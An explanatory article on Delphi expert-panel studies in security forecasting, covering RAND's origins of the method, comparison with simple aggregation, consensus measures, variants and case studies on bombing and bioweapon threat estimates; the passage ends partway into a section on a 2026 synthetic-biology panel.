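# Delphi studies with security experts: strengths, biases and comparison with simple aggregation of ratings

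## What is a Delphi study, and what is simple aggregation?

A Delphi study surveys a panel of experts over two or more rounds. The panellists fill in the same questionnaire separately, and none of them learns who gave which answer. Between rounds, the facilitator (the person or team in charge) sends the panel a summary of its answers, sometimes with the reasons people gave, and each panellist may then revise their answers. The mean or median of the answers in the last round serves as the group's judgement.

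People use the Delphi method when they need an estimate and have too little data to calculate one, as is often the case in security. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate a yearly rate from the historical record, and the record of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) is incomplete because some victims don't report attacks. An official planning for either threat will have to ask specialists, who will disagree. The official could have them meet until they reach a common view, or simply average their separate answers. In a Delphi study, the experts learn what their colleagues think, as they would in a meeting, but they answer alone and a formula combines their answers, as in simple averaging.

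### Four features and the faults of meetings

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features a procedure needs to count as Delphi: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. All four address problems with committees, which Norman Dalkey, in *The Delphi Method* (1969), blamed on dominant individuals, "noise" and group pressure toward conformity. Dalkey helped invent the technique at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, so his account is close to a statement of the designers' intentions.

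Delphi studies keep answers anonymous so that no individual dominates the group. The person who talks most tends to sway a group, but Dalkey reported very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. Rank also sways a group. The first fault listed in *The Delphi Technique*, an undated US National Security Agency article released in 2011, is that people dominate by rank, reputation or personality. When a junior analyst's estimate is anonymous, nobody can discount it because of the analyst's rank.

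Iteration means that panellists answer the same questions again. People find it hard to give up a position they have defended in front of colleagues, and Rowe and Wright point out that a private second answer lets them change their minds without losing face.

Dalkey used "noise" to mean talk that serves individual or group interests and doesn't help solve the problem, even if it sounds relevant. Controlled feedback removes this noise because panellists receive only what the facilitator passes on. This is typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and some studies add written reasons. The summary covers everyone's answers, including those of people who would have kept quiet in a meeting. However, the panel now depends on one person or team for its feedback. The NSA's author warned that whoever tabulates the responses can distort the feedback, by accident or on purpose,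 and so bias the result.

Delphi uses statistical aggregation to counter pressure to conform. The psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in experiments that group pressure can badly distort what individuals report. If the group's answer is a median, nobody has to agree on a common position, and every opinion counts toward the result. Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) described some remaining spread of opinion in the final round as normal. However, Rowe and Wright suspect that showing people only an average may bring back some of the pressure that Delphi's designers wanted to remove.

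Two of these features, anonymity and statistical aggregation, need no second round. Averaging the replies to a single anonymous questionnaire provides both, and keeps loud or senior colleagues from swaying the others. A Delphi study adds the chance to learn from other people's answers and revise, and that benefit has to justify the extra time and goodwill the study requires.

### Origins at RAND

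The US Air Force sponsored the original work in the early 1950s under the name Project Delphi (Linstone and Turoff, 1975, *The Delphi Method*). RAND researchers had begun with statistics alone, trying to identify the better forecasters by measures such as the precision of their predictions or their scores on a standard achievement test. Dalkey reports that both measures had some value, but the benefit mostly disappeared once the researchers combined individual estimates into group predictions. In 1953 Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added iteration with controlled feedback.

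Dalkey and Helmer published their account ten years later in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which gave the aim as the most reliable "opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The obvious alternative was a computer model, but according to Linstone and Turoff it would have been almost too big for the machines of the time, and its results would still have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

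Helmer and Nicholas Rescher also defended the method on philosophical grounds. As McKiernan summarises their argument in *Delphi Method*, expert opinion is a legitimate and necessary source of data where a science has not yet found its laws. The method reached a wider public in 1964, when Theodore Gordon and Helmer published forecasts for ten to fifty years ahead on subjects from automation to weapon systems. Dalkey guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned. The name stuck, although Dalkey thought it somewhat misleading because little about the procedure is oracular.

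RAND also published one of the harshest early criticisms of Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended that researchers replace it with more rigorous questionnaires and use it at most as an informal way to generate ideas.

### Seeking consensus or exposing disagreement

Linstone and Turoff were reluctant to define Delphi because they thought progress in a subject has stopped once somebody can define it explicitly. They nevertheless described it as "a method for structuring a group communication process" so that a group, as a whole, can deal with a complex problem. The method requires some feedback of what individuals contributed, some assessment of the group's view, some opportunity to revise and "some degree" of anonymity. This definition is broader than Rowe and Wright's four features, which describe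 a way of producing an estimate, because it also covers other uses, including studies that end with no single number.

The difference matters because the book describes Delphi studies with two conflicting aims. Dalkey and Helmer wanted a consensus. Murray Turoff's chapter describes the Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue and the evidence behind them. Turoff thought that decision-makers don't want a group to decide for them, and are better served by seeing all the options with the arguments for each. Ten to fifty people take part, usually before a smaller committee meets. They rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for how confident they are in it. Options rated desirable but infeasible, or feasible but undesirable, tend to prompt the most useful discussion.

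Dalkey and Helmer hoped that a panel would converge, but in a Policy Delphi early convergence may mean that the facilitator recruited people who already thought alike. Even when consensus is the goal, the facilitator can produce it by neglecting disagreements. Linstone and Turoff list this among the common causes of failure, because discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an "artificial consensus".

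### Simple aggregation

In simple aggregation, the plainest alternative to a Delphi study, a researcher collects independent answers from experts and combines them by a fixed rule, such as the mean or the median, with no exchange between the experts. Rowe and Wright call people whose answers are combined this way a "statistical group".

Dalkey showed why it helps with an argument that needs almost no assumptions. Let M be the median answer and T the true value, and suppose T lies above M. Everyone who answered below M is then further from the truth than M is. The same holds in reverse if T lies below M. The median is therefore at least as close to the truth as half the panel, whatever the answers look like, and if some people overshot the truth by a wide margin it beats them as well. For the mean, with answers x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, the guarantee takes this form:

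|x̄ − T| ≤ (|x₁ − T| + … + |xₙ − T|) / n

The error of the average is never larger than the average error. Averaging improves accuracy when overestimates and underestimates cancel. If every expert errs in the same direction, the two errors are equal and averaging does not improve accuracy. Dalkey called the general claim a very weak one. It shows that an average is a safer choice than an expert picked at random, but not whether it beats the best expert on the panel, who may be hard to identify.

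In practice the average can do better than this minimum. In 1967 Dalkey described an experiment in which ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty almanac-style questions, half by anonymous questionnaire and half in structured discussions. He concluded that if the discussion groups had first made quick anonymous guesses, the median of those guesses would have been more accurate than the consensus they reached through discussion. This small experiment on general knowledge is weak evidence about panels of security specialists. Still, showing that a method is more accurate than a meeting is not enough to establish its value, because a simple median may also be more accurate than the meeting.

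Every Delphi study that starts with numerical questions also produces a simple aggregate. Panellists answer the first round alone, before any feedback, so the mean or median of that round can stand in for a one-round survey of the same people. Rowe and Wright suggest that it may be a better benchmark than a separate survey, because the same people give the first-round and final answers, so a difference between the two cannot come from a stronger panel. They also note that panellists who expect others to see their estimates may think harder than people who answer a single questionnaire. If so, the first-round average is slightly better than an ordinary survey's, and comparing it with the final round understates what a Delphi study gains over such a survey.

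The benchmark can also be unreliable for more mundane reasons. Some studies open with free-text questions, which can't be averaged, so the first round of ratings has to serve as the benchmark, even though panellists have by then seen a list of issues drawn from one another's replies. When panellists drop out between rounds, part of the change from the first average to the final one may only reflect who left.

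### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose five analysts estimate how many people work at a secret weapons plant, and the true figure is 450. Their first answers are 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500. The facilitator reports the median, 200, and in the second round they answer 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220. The range of answers has shrunk from 400 to 40, which most people would call a consensus. But the median is still 200, which is 250 too low, and the mean has fallen from 250 to 200, further from the true figure. The analyst who first answered 500, the closest estimate, lowered it to 220 or less after seeing the median.

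Real panels do not always behave like this. In the early studies summarized in Dalkey's 1967 paper, where the researchers could check the answers, opinions converged and the median moved toward the truth more often than not. Where they could not, Dalkey wrote, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". Panel members cannot tell from convergence alone whether they are getting closer to the truth.

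Agreement is some evidence of accuracy when people reach it independently. In the student experiments that RAND ran in 1968, Dalkey measured how widely the answers to each question were scattered and how far the median was from the truth. The correlation was 0.26, so scatter accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in error. The relationship was much clearer in averages over many questions, where error rose linearly with scatter. Wide scatter is therefore a fair sign that a set of questions is hard, but a poor guide to whether the panel has any particular one right. Agreement that appears only after feedback is even weaker evidence, because the answers are no longer independent.

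Experts can also share a mistake from the start. The NSA article raises the concern that a misconception common to a whole profession would survive a Delphi exercise, because the procedure does not require panellists to look at data. More rounds do not help with that, and Rowe and Wright advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when panellists have good reasons to differ.

### What security experts judge

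Security panels make roughly five kinds of judgement, which differ in how far they can be checked against later events.

| Judgement | Example | Can events check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is a biological attack that kills over 100 people within ten years? | Yes, but only across many such forecasts |
| Quantity | How many hospitals will report a ransomware attack next year? | Yes, once someone has counted |
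| Severity rating | How serious, from 1 to 5, would the loss of a regional power grid be? | Only if it happens and the points on the scale stand for measurable losses |
| Priority ranking | Which of ten threats should receive money first? | In part, where the order rests on predictions |
| Policy recommendation | Should the state license firms that make synthetic DNA? | Not directly |

A single probability forecast is hard to check. If a panel gives an attack a 5 per cent chance and it happens, the panel may have been wrong, or an unlikely event may have occurred. Over a few hundred forecasts it becomes easier to tell, because events given a 5 per cent chance should happen about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this match between forecasts and outcomes calibration. Catastrophic attacks are too rare to supply hundreds of cases, so the forecasts that matter most are the hardest to check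 this way. Estimates of quantities are easier to check if someone eventually learns the true number, but nobody ever learned how many bombs it would have taken to cripple American munitions plants.

Panellists may also not be rating the same thing. The NSA article gives the example of a survey on the value of sources of electronic intelligence, meaning signals such as radar emissions. A Navy expert can rate what a source is worth to the Navy, but not to the Air Force, and so cannot rate its worth to the intelligence community as a whole. An average of such ratings is hard to interpret.

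Rankings and recommendations depend partly on values. Dalkey held that value judgements tend to be vaguer than factual ones and closer to speculation. Turoff went further and wrote that a policy issue has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". For a recommendation, agreement may be the only thing a Delphi study can measure, unless the facilitator separates out the predictions it contains. For example, whether licensing DNA firms is a good idea depends partly on what people are willing to give up for safety, but whether a licence would stop a given kind of order from going through is a factual question that a panel can get wrong.

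## How does a study get from the first questionnaire to a declared consensus?

Rowe and Wright give advice on each step of a Delphi study, from choosing the panel to combining the final answers. Their evidence is uneven because few experimenters have varied one feature of the method at a time, and they warn that later research may overturn their advice. Facilitators' actual practice is best documented in medicine, which has used the method more than any other field since the 1980s, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies from the health sciences published between January 2018 and April 2021. Security panels follow the same steps, though their practices may differ.

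### Choosing the panel

Rowe and Wright recommend between five and twenty experts who know the subject but come from different parts of it. Knowledge matters because people with no idea of the answer have little reason to keep their first guess and will drift toward the group's average, which in a panel of novices is an average of uninformed guesses. In an experiment they cite, Jolson and Rossow questioned a panel of computing staff and a panel of naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on the others. Research on forecasting suggests that experts are better at judging the present than at predicting change, so malware analysts may be a better source on how common an attack technique is today than on how common it will be in five years.

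A varied panel is useful because people with different knowledge can fill one another's gaps and correct misunderstandings. A panel on ransomware in hospitals might need hospital managers and insurers as well as malware analysts. Schifano and Niederberger point out that mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones, so a facilitator can raise agreement by inviting similar people. They also warn that if one profession outnumbers the others, its views will dominate the average, and advise keeping the groups balanced.

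Evidence on panel size is limited. Rowe and Wright cite mathematical models by Hogarth in which accuracy stops improving above a certain group size. They also cite two experiments, with panels of three to eleven people, that found no clear differences between sizes. The upper limit of twenty is mostly a judgement about cost and how much feedback people can absorb. Health researchers often use much larger panels. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, the median first-round panel had 31 members and the largest had 1,014.

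Facilitators have to invite far more people than they need. For *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024) invited 1,072 specialists to a Delphi study on how to report Delphi studies. Of these invitations, 934 could be delivered, and 91 people completed the first round. The people who accept may care more about the subject, or have more of a stake in the result, than those who ignore the email.

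### The first questionnaire

In the classical procedure, the first round consists of open questions. The facilitator might ask which threats to the power grid deserve attention, merge the replies into one list and have the panel rate each threat in the second round. Panellists first see one another's ratings in the third round. Most facilitators now skip the open round. In Schifano and Niederberger's sample, 22 per cent of studies began with open questions only, while about three quarters began with closed questions, usually with space for comments. Starting with closed questions saves time, but the panel then judges a list that somebody else drew up and may never discuss a threat missing from it. Rowe and Wright think the open round is probably valuable but found little research on it.

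Wording can change answers more than any later feedback does. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 American survey in which 96 per cent said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 per cent did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. They recommend short, clear definitions without emotive words. A panel asked about "serious cyberattacks", for example, needs to know whether a stolen customer database counts. They also recommend giving both sides of a risk (a defence that stops 60 per cent of attacks lets 40 per cent through), because people respond differently when they see only one. Irrelevant details are best left out, since panellists may assume they matter.

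Rowe and Wright prefer to ask for probabilities as frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar hospitals will suffer a ransomware attack next year. People tend to treat their own case as special. In one survey, 80 per cent of entrepreneurs put their chances of success at 70 per cent or better, although only about a third of new businesses survive. Asking about a whole class of cases counteracts this tendency, but it doesn't help much with an attack that belongs to no obvious class. Facilitators can also check whether answers are coherent. If an analyst's probabilities for four rival explanations of an intrusion add up to 130 per cent, the facilitator should show the analyst the total and ask for a correction. Totals above 100 per cent become more common as the number of alternatives grows.

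The length of the rating scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. In an experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, Lange and colleagues compared scales of three, five and nine points with a consensus threshold of 75 per cent. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most, partly because the definition of agreement covered a different number of points on each scale.

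### Feedback and revision

Rowe and Wright recommend sending panellists the mean or median together with everyone's reasons. In their own experiment, people received only averages, only reasons, or nothing before answering again. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved most. Classical Delphi facilitators ask for reasons only from people whose answers fall outside the middle 50%. Rowe and Wright tentatively favour asking everybody, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two analysts may both call an attack unlikely, one because the attackers lack skill and the other because the defences are good. If the defences turn out to be weak, only the second analyst needs to revise.

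Facilitators sent back a summary of the group's answers in 93 per cent of the reviewed studies, and in 46 per cent of studies panellists also saw their own previous answer. Schifano and Niederberger found that 62 per cent of studies did not report how the researchers analysed written comments, so readers of those studies cannot tell which arguments reached the panel or how far the facilitator had rephrased them.

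The facilitator also has to decide whether the panel should vote again on items it has already agreed on. Niederberger and colleagues dropped such items, which keeps the questionnaire short. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) had the panel vote on them again in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a Delphi study of what researchers should report about consensus methods. Before the first round, they set a threshold of 80 per cent agreement, which an item had to meet in two rounds. An item on patient and public involvement received 87.5 per cent agreement in the first round, 73.1 per cent in the second and 76.0 per cent in the third. Had they dropped each item as soon as it passed, they would have recorded a consensus on this item that the later votes did not support.

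Some facilitators also rewrite items between rounds in response to comments. This can remove ambiguity, but panellists then answer a different question, so agreement may rise because the statement is blander and not because anyone changed their mind.

### Stopping and combining the answers

Khodyakov and colleagues describe studies as ending when answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a set number of rounds. Rowe and Wright favour stability, meaning that answers no longer change much between rounds, and think three structured rounds are generally enough, not counting an open first round. In one experiment they cite, the quality of estimates improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off. In another, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Panellists also tend to drop out as the rounds go on.

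In Schifano and Niederberger's sample, 54 per cent of studies had three rounds and 36 per cent had two. As a stopping criterion, 30 per cent used a number of rounds, 23 per cent used consensus and only 9 per cent used stability. For nearly half, the reason for stopping was unclear. A facilitator who stops as soon as agreement crosses a threshold will sometimes stop at a temporary high, like the one in the first ACCORD vote. A fixed number of rounds at least prevents the facilitator from choosing a convenient moment to stop.

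Rowe and Wright recommend giving each expert's estimate equal weight in the final answer. If a few extreme estimates might distort the result, they suggest using the median or a mean that excludes them. Giving better experts more weight would make sense if anyone could identify them, but forecasters on rare problems seldom have a track record, and a good record may be luck. Self-rated expertise is not a reliable substitute. Two of the studies Rowe and Wright cite found some value in it, and four found none.

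### Variants and the steps they change

"Modified Delphi" is the most common label and the least informative. Schifano and Niederberger found it in 43 per cent of the studies they reviewed. The label could mean a closed first round, a fixed number of rounds or a meeting of the panel. Some researchers counted the absence of a meeting as a modification, although the classical method has none. Khodyakov and colleagues trace the label to health researchers who added in-person discussions and a formal measure of consensus. In *Delphi based consensus study into planning for chemical incidents* (2004), Crawford, Mackway-Jones and colleagues reported that 39 experts agreed on 183 of 322 statements about preparing for and responding to a chemical incident after three rounds. Groups at a conference then discussed the remaining topics.

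A Policy Delphi changes the choice of panel and the stopping point, since the facilitator is looking for opposing views and not for convergence.

Real-time Delphi removes the separate rounds. Panellists answer on a website, see the group's current median and comments straight away, and can change their answers as often as they like until the site closes. Schifano and Niederberger cite comparisons that found no significant difference in overall results between real-time and classical studies, though one analysis suggested that people revise less often in real time and move closer to the group mean when they do. Early respondents see a summary of only a few answers, while late ones see a summary of nearly the whole panel's. The software also has to store each person's first answer so that researchers can compare the final result with the initial average.

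Other variants let panellists talk between rounds. In the nominal group technique, people meet, write down ideas alone, present them in turn, discuss them and then vote or estimate privately. Participants know who argued for what, but not how each person voted. Experiments comparing the accuracy of the nominal group technique with Delphi's have had mixed results. Rowe and Wright prefer Delphi because it is cheaper and panellists need not gather in one place.

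Barry Boehm and John Farquhar devised Wideband Delphi in the 1970s to estimate how much work a software project would take. The estimators first meet to discuss the task, then fill in forms anonymously. The coordinator circulates a summary and calls another meeting to discuss the points where estimates differ most. Everyone then estimates again. Planning Poker is a faster version for software teams. Each member privately picks a numbered card, and they all reveal their cards at once. The people with the lowest and highest cards explain their choices, and the team picks again until it agrees.

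Williams, Gegick and Meneely (2008), in *Protection Poker*, adapted the game to security. For each planned feature of a program, team members estimate how easy an attack would be and how valuable the data or other asset at stake is, using cards marked 1, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. The risk is the product of the two numbers:

security risk = ease of attack × value of the asset

If a team gives its password table a value of 100 and a table of baseball statistics a value of 1, a feature that touches the passwords and has an ease of 5 scores 500, while a feature that exposes the statistics and has an ease of 40 scores 40. The team would focus its security effort on the passwords, even though the statistics are much easier to reach. The scores have no units, so they rank features within a project but don't measure expected losses. The ranking also depends on the assumption that a 40 is five times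 as easy to attack, or as valuable, as an 8.

Protection Poker differs greatly from a classical Delphi study, because everyone sees who played which card and the team must agree on a number. Williams and colleagues warn that Planning Poker goes wrong when people defer to the most important person in the room. Their main aim with Protection Poker was to spread knowledge. Williams roughly estimates that 70 per cent of the value of a Planning Poker session comes from the conversation and 20 per cent from the estimate. Williams and colleagues tried Protection Poker in a university course, where the students discussed ways of attacking their own software, but they did not test whether the risk scores were accurate.

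The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps private estimates and statistical aggregation but adds a discussion between its two rounds. Panellists first research the question and answer alone. The facilitator then shows them the anonymised answers and leads a discussion, in person or remotely, to bring out evidence and clear up misunderstandings about the question. Panellists don't have to agree. They answer again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers, usually with equal weights.

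For a quantity, the protocol uses a question in four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, in per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The limits come first because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it and give too narrow a range, a bias that Rowe and Wright also warn about. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, lets the facilitator convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an analyst expects 40 hospitals to report an attack, gives limits of 20 and 100, and is 60 per cent confident in them. To estimate an 80 per cent range, the facilitator stretches each side by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 40 − 20 × 80/60, or about 13, and the upper limit 40 + 60 × 80/60, or 120. This stretching is a convention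 and does not make a badly judged range reliable.

### Measuring agreement and stability

In 81 per cent of the studies Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, researchers defined consensus as percentage agreement, the share of the panel that chose certain points on the scale. The median threshold was 75 per cent, with a range of 40 to 100. Other measures describe the spread of answers. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, and the coefficient of variation is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The same standard deviation therefore gives a lower coefficient when ratings are high, which can make agreement look closer on serious threats than on minor ones.

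Suppose eight experts rate the severity of a software flaw from 1 to 9, see a summary of the ratings, and rate it again.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 |
| Median | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Interquartile range | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Share rating it 7 or more | 50% | 50% |
| Share rating it 6 or more | 63% | 75% |

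The panel has reached consensus in the second round if the facilitator's rule is an interquartile range of at most 2. It has not if the rule is that 75 per cent must rate the flaw 7 or more, because only four of the eight experts did so, the same number as in the first round. If a rating of 6 or more is enough, the panel has reached consensus. The interquartile range shows whether the ratings are close together anywhere on the scale, while the percentage rule tests whether enough experts consider the flaw severe. A company deciding whether to interrupt its services for an urgent repair probably needs to know whether the experts consider the flaw severe. The choice of rule does not affect the median, which is still 6.5, as it was before the experts saw one another's ratings.

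Kendall's W measures agreement when experts rank several items. If m experts rank n items, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total of ranks and the average total, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the items' rank totals are all equal. If three experts rank three threats in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18 and W is 1. If one of them reverses the order, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, S is 2 and W drops to 0.11. With so few experts, one dissenter can remove nearly all the measured agreement.

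All of these measures describe a single round, so a researcher has to compare rounds to assess stability, preferably person by person. In the eight-expert example, a facilitator who looked only at the median would call the result stable, but five experts changed their ratings, assuming the experts kept the same order from lowest to highest.

*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) used weighted kappa to track how individuals' answers changed between rounds. This statistic compares two sets of answers and corrects for matches expected by chance, with a value of 1 meaning perfect agreement. Over three rounds, twelve students of nursing and related professions said whether they agreed with eight statements about teamwork and ranked them by importance. Holey and colleagues saw a trend toward greater stability, but kappa between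 successive rounds rose for only five statements and fell for three. By the third round, all twelve students agreed with one of the statements, and their importance rankings for it were the second most tightly clustered of the eight. Yet kappa for those rankings was only 0.49, so individual students were still changing their rankings even though the group's answers had largely settled.

Their data also show how easily a percentage can mislead in a small panel. Agreement with another statement rose from 58 per cent to 70, then fell to 59. Two students had skipped the second round, and both disagreed with the statement when they returned.

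### Fixing the threshold in advance

In the eight-expert example, a facilitator who chose the rule after seeing the ratings could report either result. Fixing the rule beforehand guards against this, but many researchers do not do so, or do not say that they did. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, drew a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 86 studies reported consensus, but only 42 of those 86 had specified a threshold in advance. Facilitators stopped after a set number of rounds in 70 of the 100 studies, and the decision to stop depended on consensus in only 23.

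Schifano and Niederberger's more recent figures are no more encouraging. In 36 per cent of the studies they reviewed, the researchers reported defining consensus in advance. In 3 per cent they reported doing so afterwards, and the rest left the timing unclear. The review covered only studies that defined consensus, so the share that did so in advance is probably lower in the wider literature.

The choice of consensus measure matters even when a facilitator makes it in advance. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round study 1,000 times with panels of 6 to 50 people. They scored how much each of nine measures depended on features of the study, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Seven measures scored between 0.200 and 0.504 for dependence on the experts' willingness to conform to the group. The interquartile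 range depended little on conformity (0.083) but depended on panel size more than any other measure did (0.396). Although the experts were simulated, the results suggest that a high consensus score can come from experts conforming to the group as well as from a convincing argument, and that interquartile ranges from panels of different sizes are hard to compare.

### Reporting standards

Three sets of reporting guidelines now exist, all from health research. CREDES (2017) was developed in palliative care. ACCORD (Gattrell and colleagues, January 2024) has 35 items and covers any consensus method in biomedicine. DELPHISTAR (Niederberger and colleagues, August 2024) has 38 items and covers only Delphi studies, in the health and social sciences.

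Researchers who follow ACCORD report how they defined consensus and why, whether panellists voted again on items that had already passed, and whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions. The committee's role matters because it can change the outcome. In Gattrell and colleagues' own study, the panel failed to agree on the item about patients and the public, and the steering committee then voted eleven to nil to restore it.

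DELPHISTAR includes the stopping criterion, the content of the feedback and the results of every round. Readers need those results to compare the first-round average with the final one. Surprisingly, the DELPHISTAR panel left out how a study handled anonymity, which Rowe and Wright count among the defining features of the method. Only 49 per cent thought it important to report. The panel also left out whether the findings hold outside the study, an item that won 74 per cent support, one point short of the threshold.

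*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* reports that none of these guidelines is widely adopted yet. However, *Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods* notes that at least one medical journal has strongly encouraged authors to use ACCORD since July 2024. Security researchers have no equivalent. Gattrell and colleagues intend ACCORD only for health, but most of its items would apply unchanged to a panel on ransomware. The RAND manual by Khodyakov and colleagues is meant for any discipline and includes a checklist for judging other people's Delphi studies.

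## Have panels on national security threats come to agree?

Few Delphi studies of national security threats are public. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, found 19,831 journal articles that used or discussed the method by May 2022. Only 4.4 per cent of them fall into the leftover category that includes military science, along with arts, music, education and other fields. The first military users published in RAND reports because their subject was sensitive. In the 1970s Eisbernd, a US Air Force major, found little sign that the Defense Department used Delphi, although it had often adopted new planning techniques early. Eisbernd's study, *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, drew only on unclassified sources and may have missed secret panels.

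Panels with public results have agreed on some questions but not others. One narrowed its estimates from a hundredfold range to about a twofold range. Members of another still disagreed widely about the chance of a biological attack. Two recent panels agreed more easily on who should act, or on what is lacking, than on which threats matter most.

### The bombing estimate

Dalkey and Helmer's panel at RAND had seven members: four economists, a specialist in how physical targets withstand attack, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The panel estimated the size of a Soviet attack on munitions plants in 20-kiloton bombs, roughly as powerful as those dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a short history of RAND's early work, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds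 of questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

The expert who first said 5,000 came down to 360 or less, and whoever said 50 more than tripled the estimate. With one answer of 5,000 and none below 50, the mean of the seven first answers was at least 757, more than twice the highest closing answer, so RAND would have reported a much larger number if it had simply taken the mean of the first round. The median may have moved far less, so how much the extra rounds mattered depends partly on which average RAND would otherwise have used.

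As facilitators, Dalkey and Helmer could influence the panel's final estimates. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) tabulates these estimates in two versions, one of them "corrected", so the study's final figures are not simply the experts' last answers.

Sackman, a critic of the method at RAND, thought Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". A more charitable explanation is that the seven experts pooled what they knew. An economist would know which factories the country needed most, and a vulnerability specialist would know how many bombs it took to destroy one, so each had good reason to revise after hearing from the other. The narrower range fits both explanations. To tell them apart, RAND would have needed a second panel that answered the same question with different feedback, or with none.

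Convergence alone is weak evidence for either explanation. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide first-round spread usually shrinks with every later round.

Although the panel members came to agree, the armed services were divided over the study. The Air Force, which flew long-range bombers, welcomed it, but heise online reports that the Navy rejected it. The report stayed secret for about ten years, so for most of that time few outsiders could question the estimate or the panel's method.

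### Attacks within ten years

A later panel of 59 experts judged, in two rounds, how likely a large biological attack was within ten years (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015). The experts still disagreed widely after the second round, and their answers differed by profession and by age. The question mattered for policy because the US government had stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, which give influenza viruses new abilities, until someone had weighed their risks against their benefits. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, the paper reporting the panel, argued that such an analysis first requires a judgement of how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security and how far legitimate research is at risk of misuse.

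If the experts had disagreed only because each knew facts that others lacked, a second round with good feedback should have brought them closer together. Their disagreement may instead have come from experience that is hard to summarize, such as a career spent studying what laboratories can do or what hostile groups want to do. The feedback may also have contained too little information to change anyone's mind. Either way, because ratings were linked to profession and age, the average depends on whom the researchers invited.

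The same team found more agreement when it asked about policy. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports a modified Delphi study with American experts in biosecurity and biodefence. It covered defensive laboratory research on dangerous agents, which can improve risk assessments but could also lead to an escape or give attackers useful results. The findings supported continuing this research at federal level, with continued review and oversight. However, the study left open which research nobody should do (the "red line") and when scientists know enough about a topic to stop, the two questions that matter most to an official deciding whether to approve a particular experiment.

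In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar used simple aggregation on a similar question. He sent one questionnaire to specialists in weapons proliferation and averaged the 85 replies, without showing respondents one another's answers. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at about 16 per cent within five years and 29 per cent within ten.

The Lugar survey and the Boddie study differ in their experts, their decade and the weapon they asked about, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which method did better. Comparing the first-round and final averages of Boddie's own panel would be more useful. A wide spread in the second round does not show whether the average moved, since experts can shift in the same direction and stay just as far apart.

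The ten-year periods in both studies are now over, and there has been no nuclear attack and no publicly known large biological attack. An expert who put the chance of a biological attack at 90 per cent gave a 10 per cent chance to no attack, while one who said 10 per cent gave it 90 per cent, so the outcome favours the second expert by nine to one. It favours an expert who said 20 per cent over one who said 50 per cent by only 1.6 to one (0.8 divided by 0.5), which is weak evidence. Lugar's average of 29 per cent gave a 71 per cent chance to a decade without a nuclear attack. The outcome fits that forecast, but it fits a forecast of 5 per cent slightly better.

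### Thirteen biosecurity experts and a weaker kind of consensus

Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, expected conflicting views, so they defined a weaker kind of agreement. They studied biological weapons made with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms or their parts for chosen purposes. They contacted 25 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and interviewed 13 of them in February 2024. The panel came from government institutes, the armed forces, industry, universities and non-governmental organisations. Twelve members answered the two rounds of online surveys, and ten joined the workshops.

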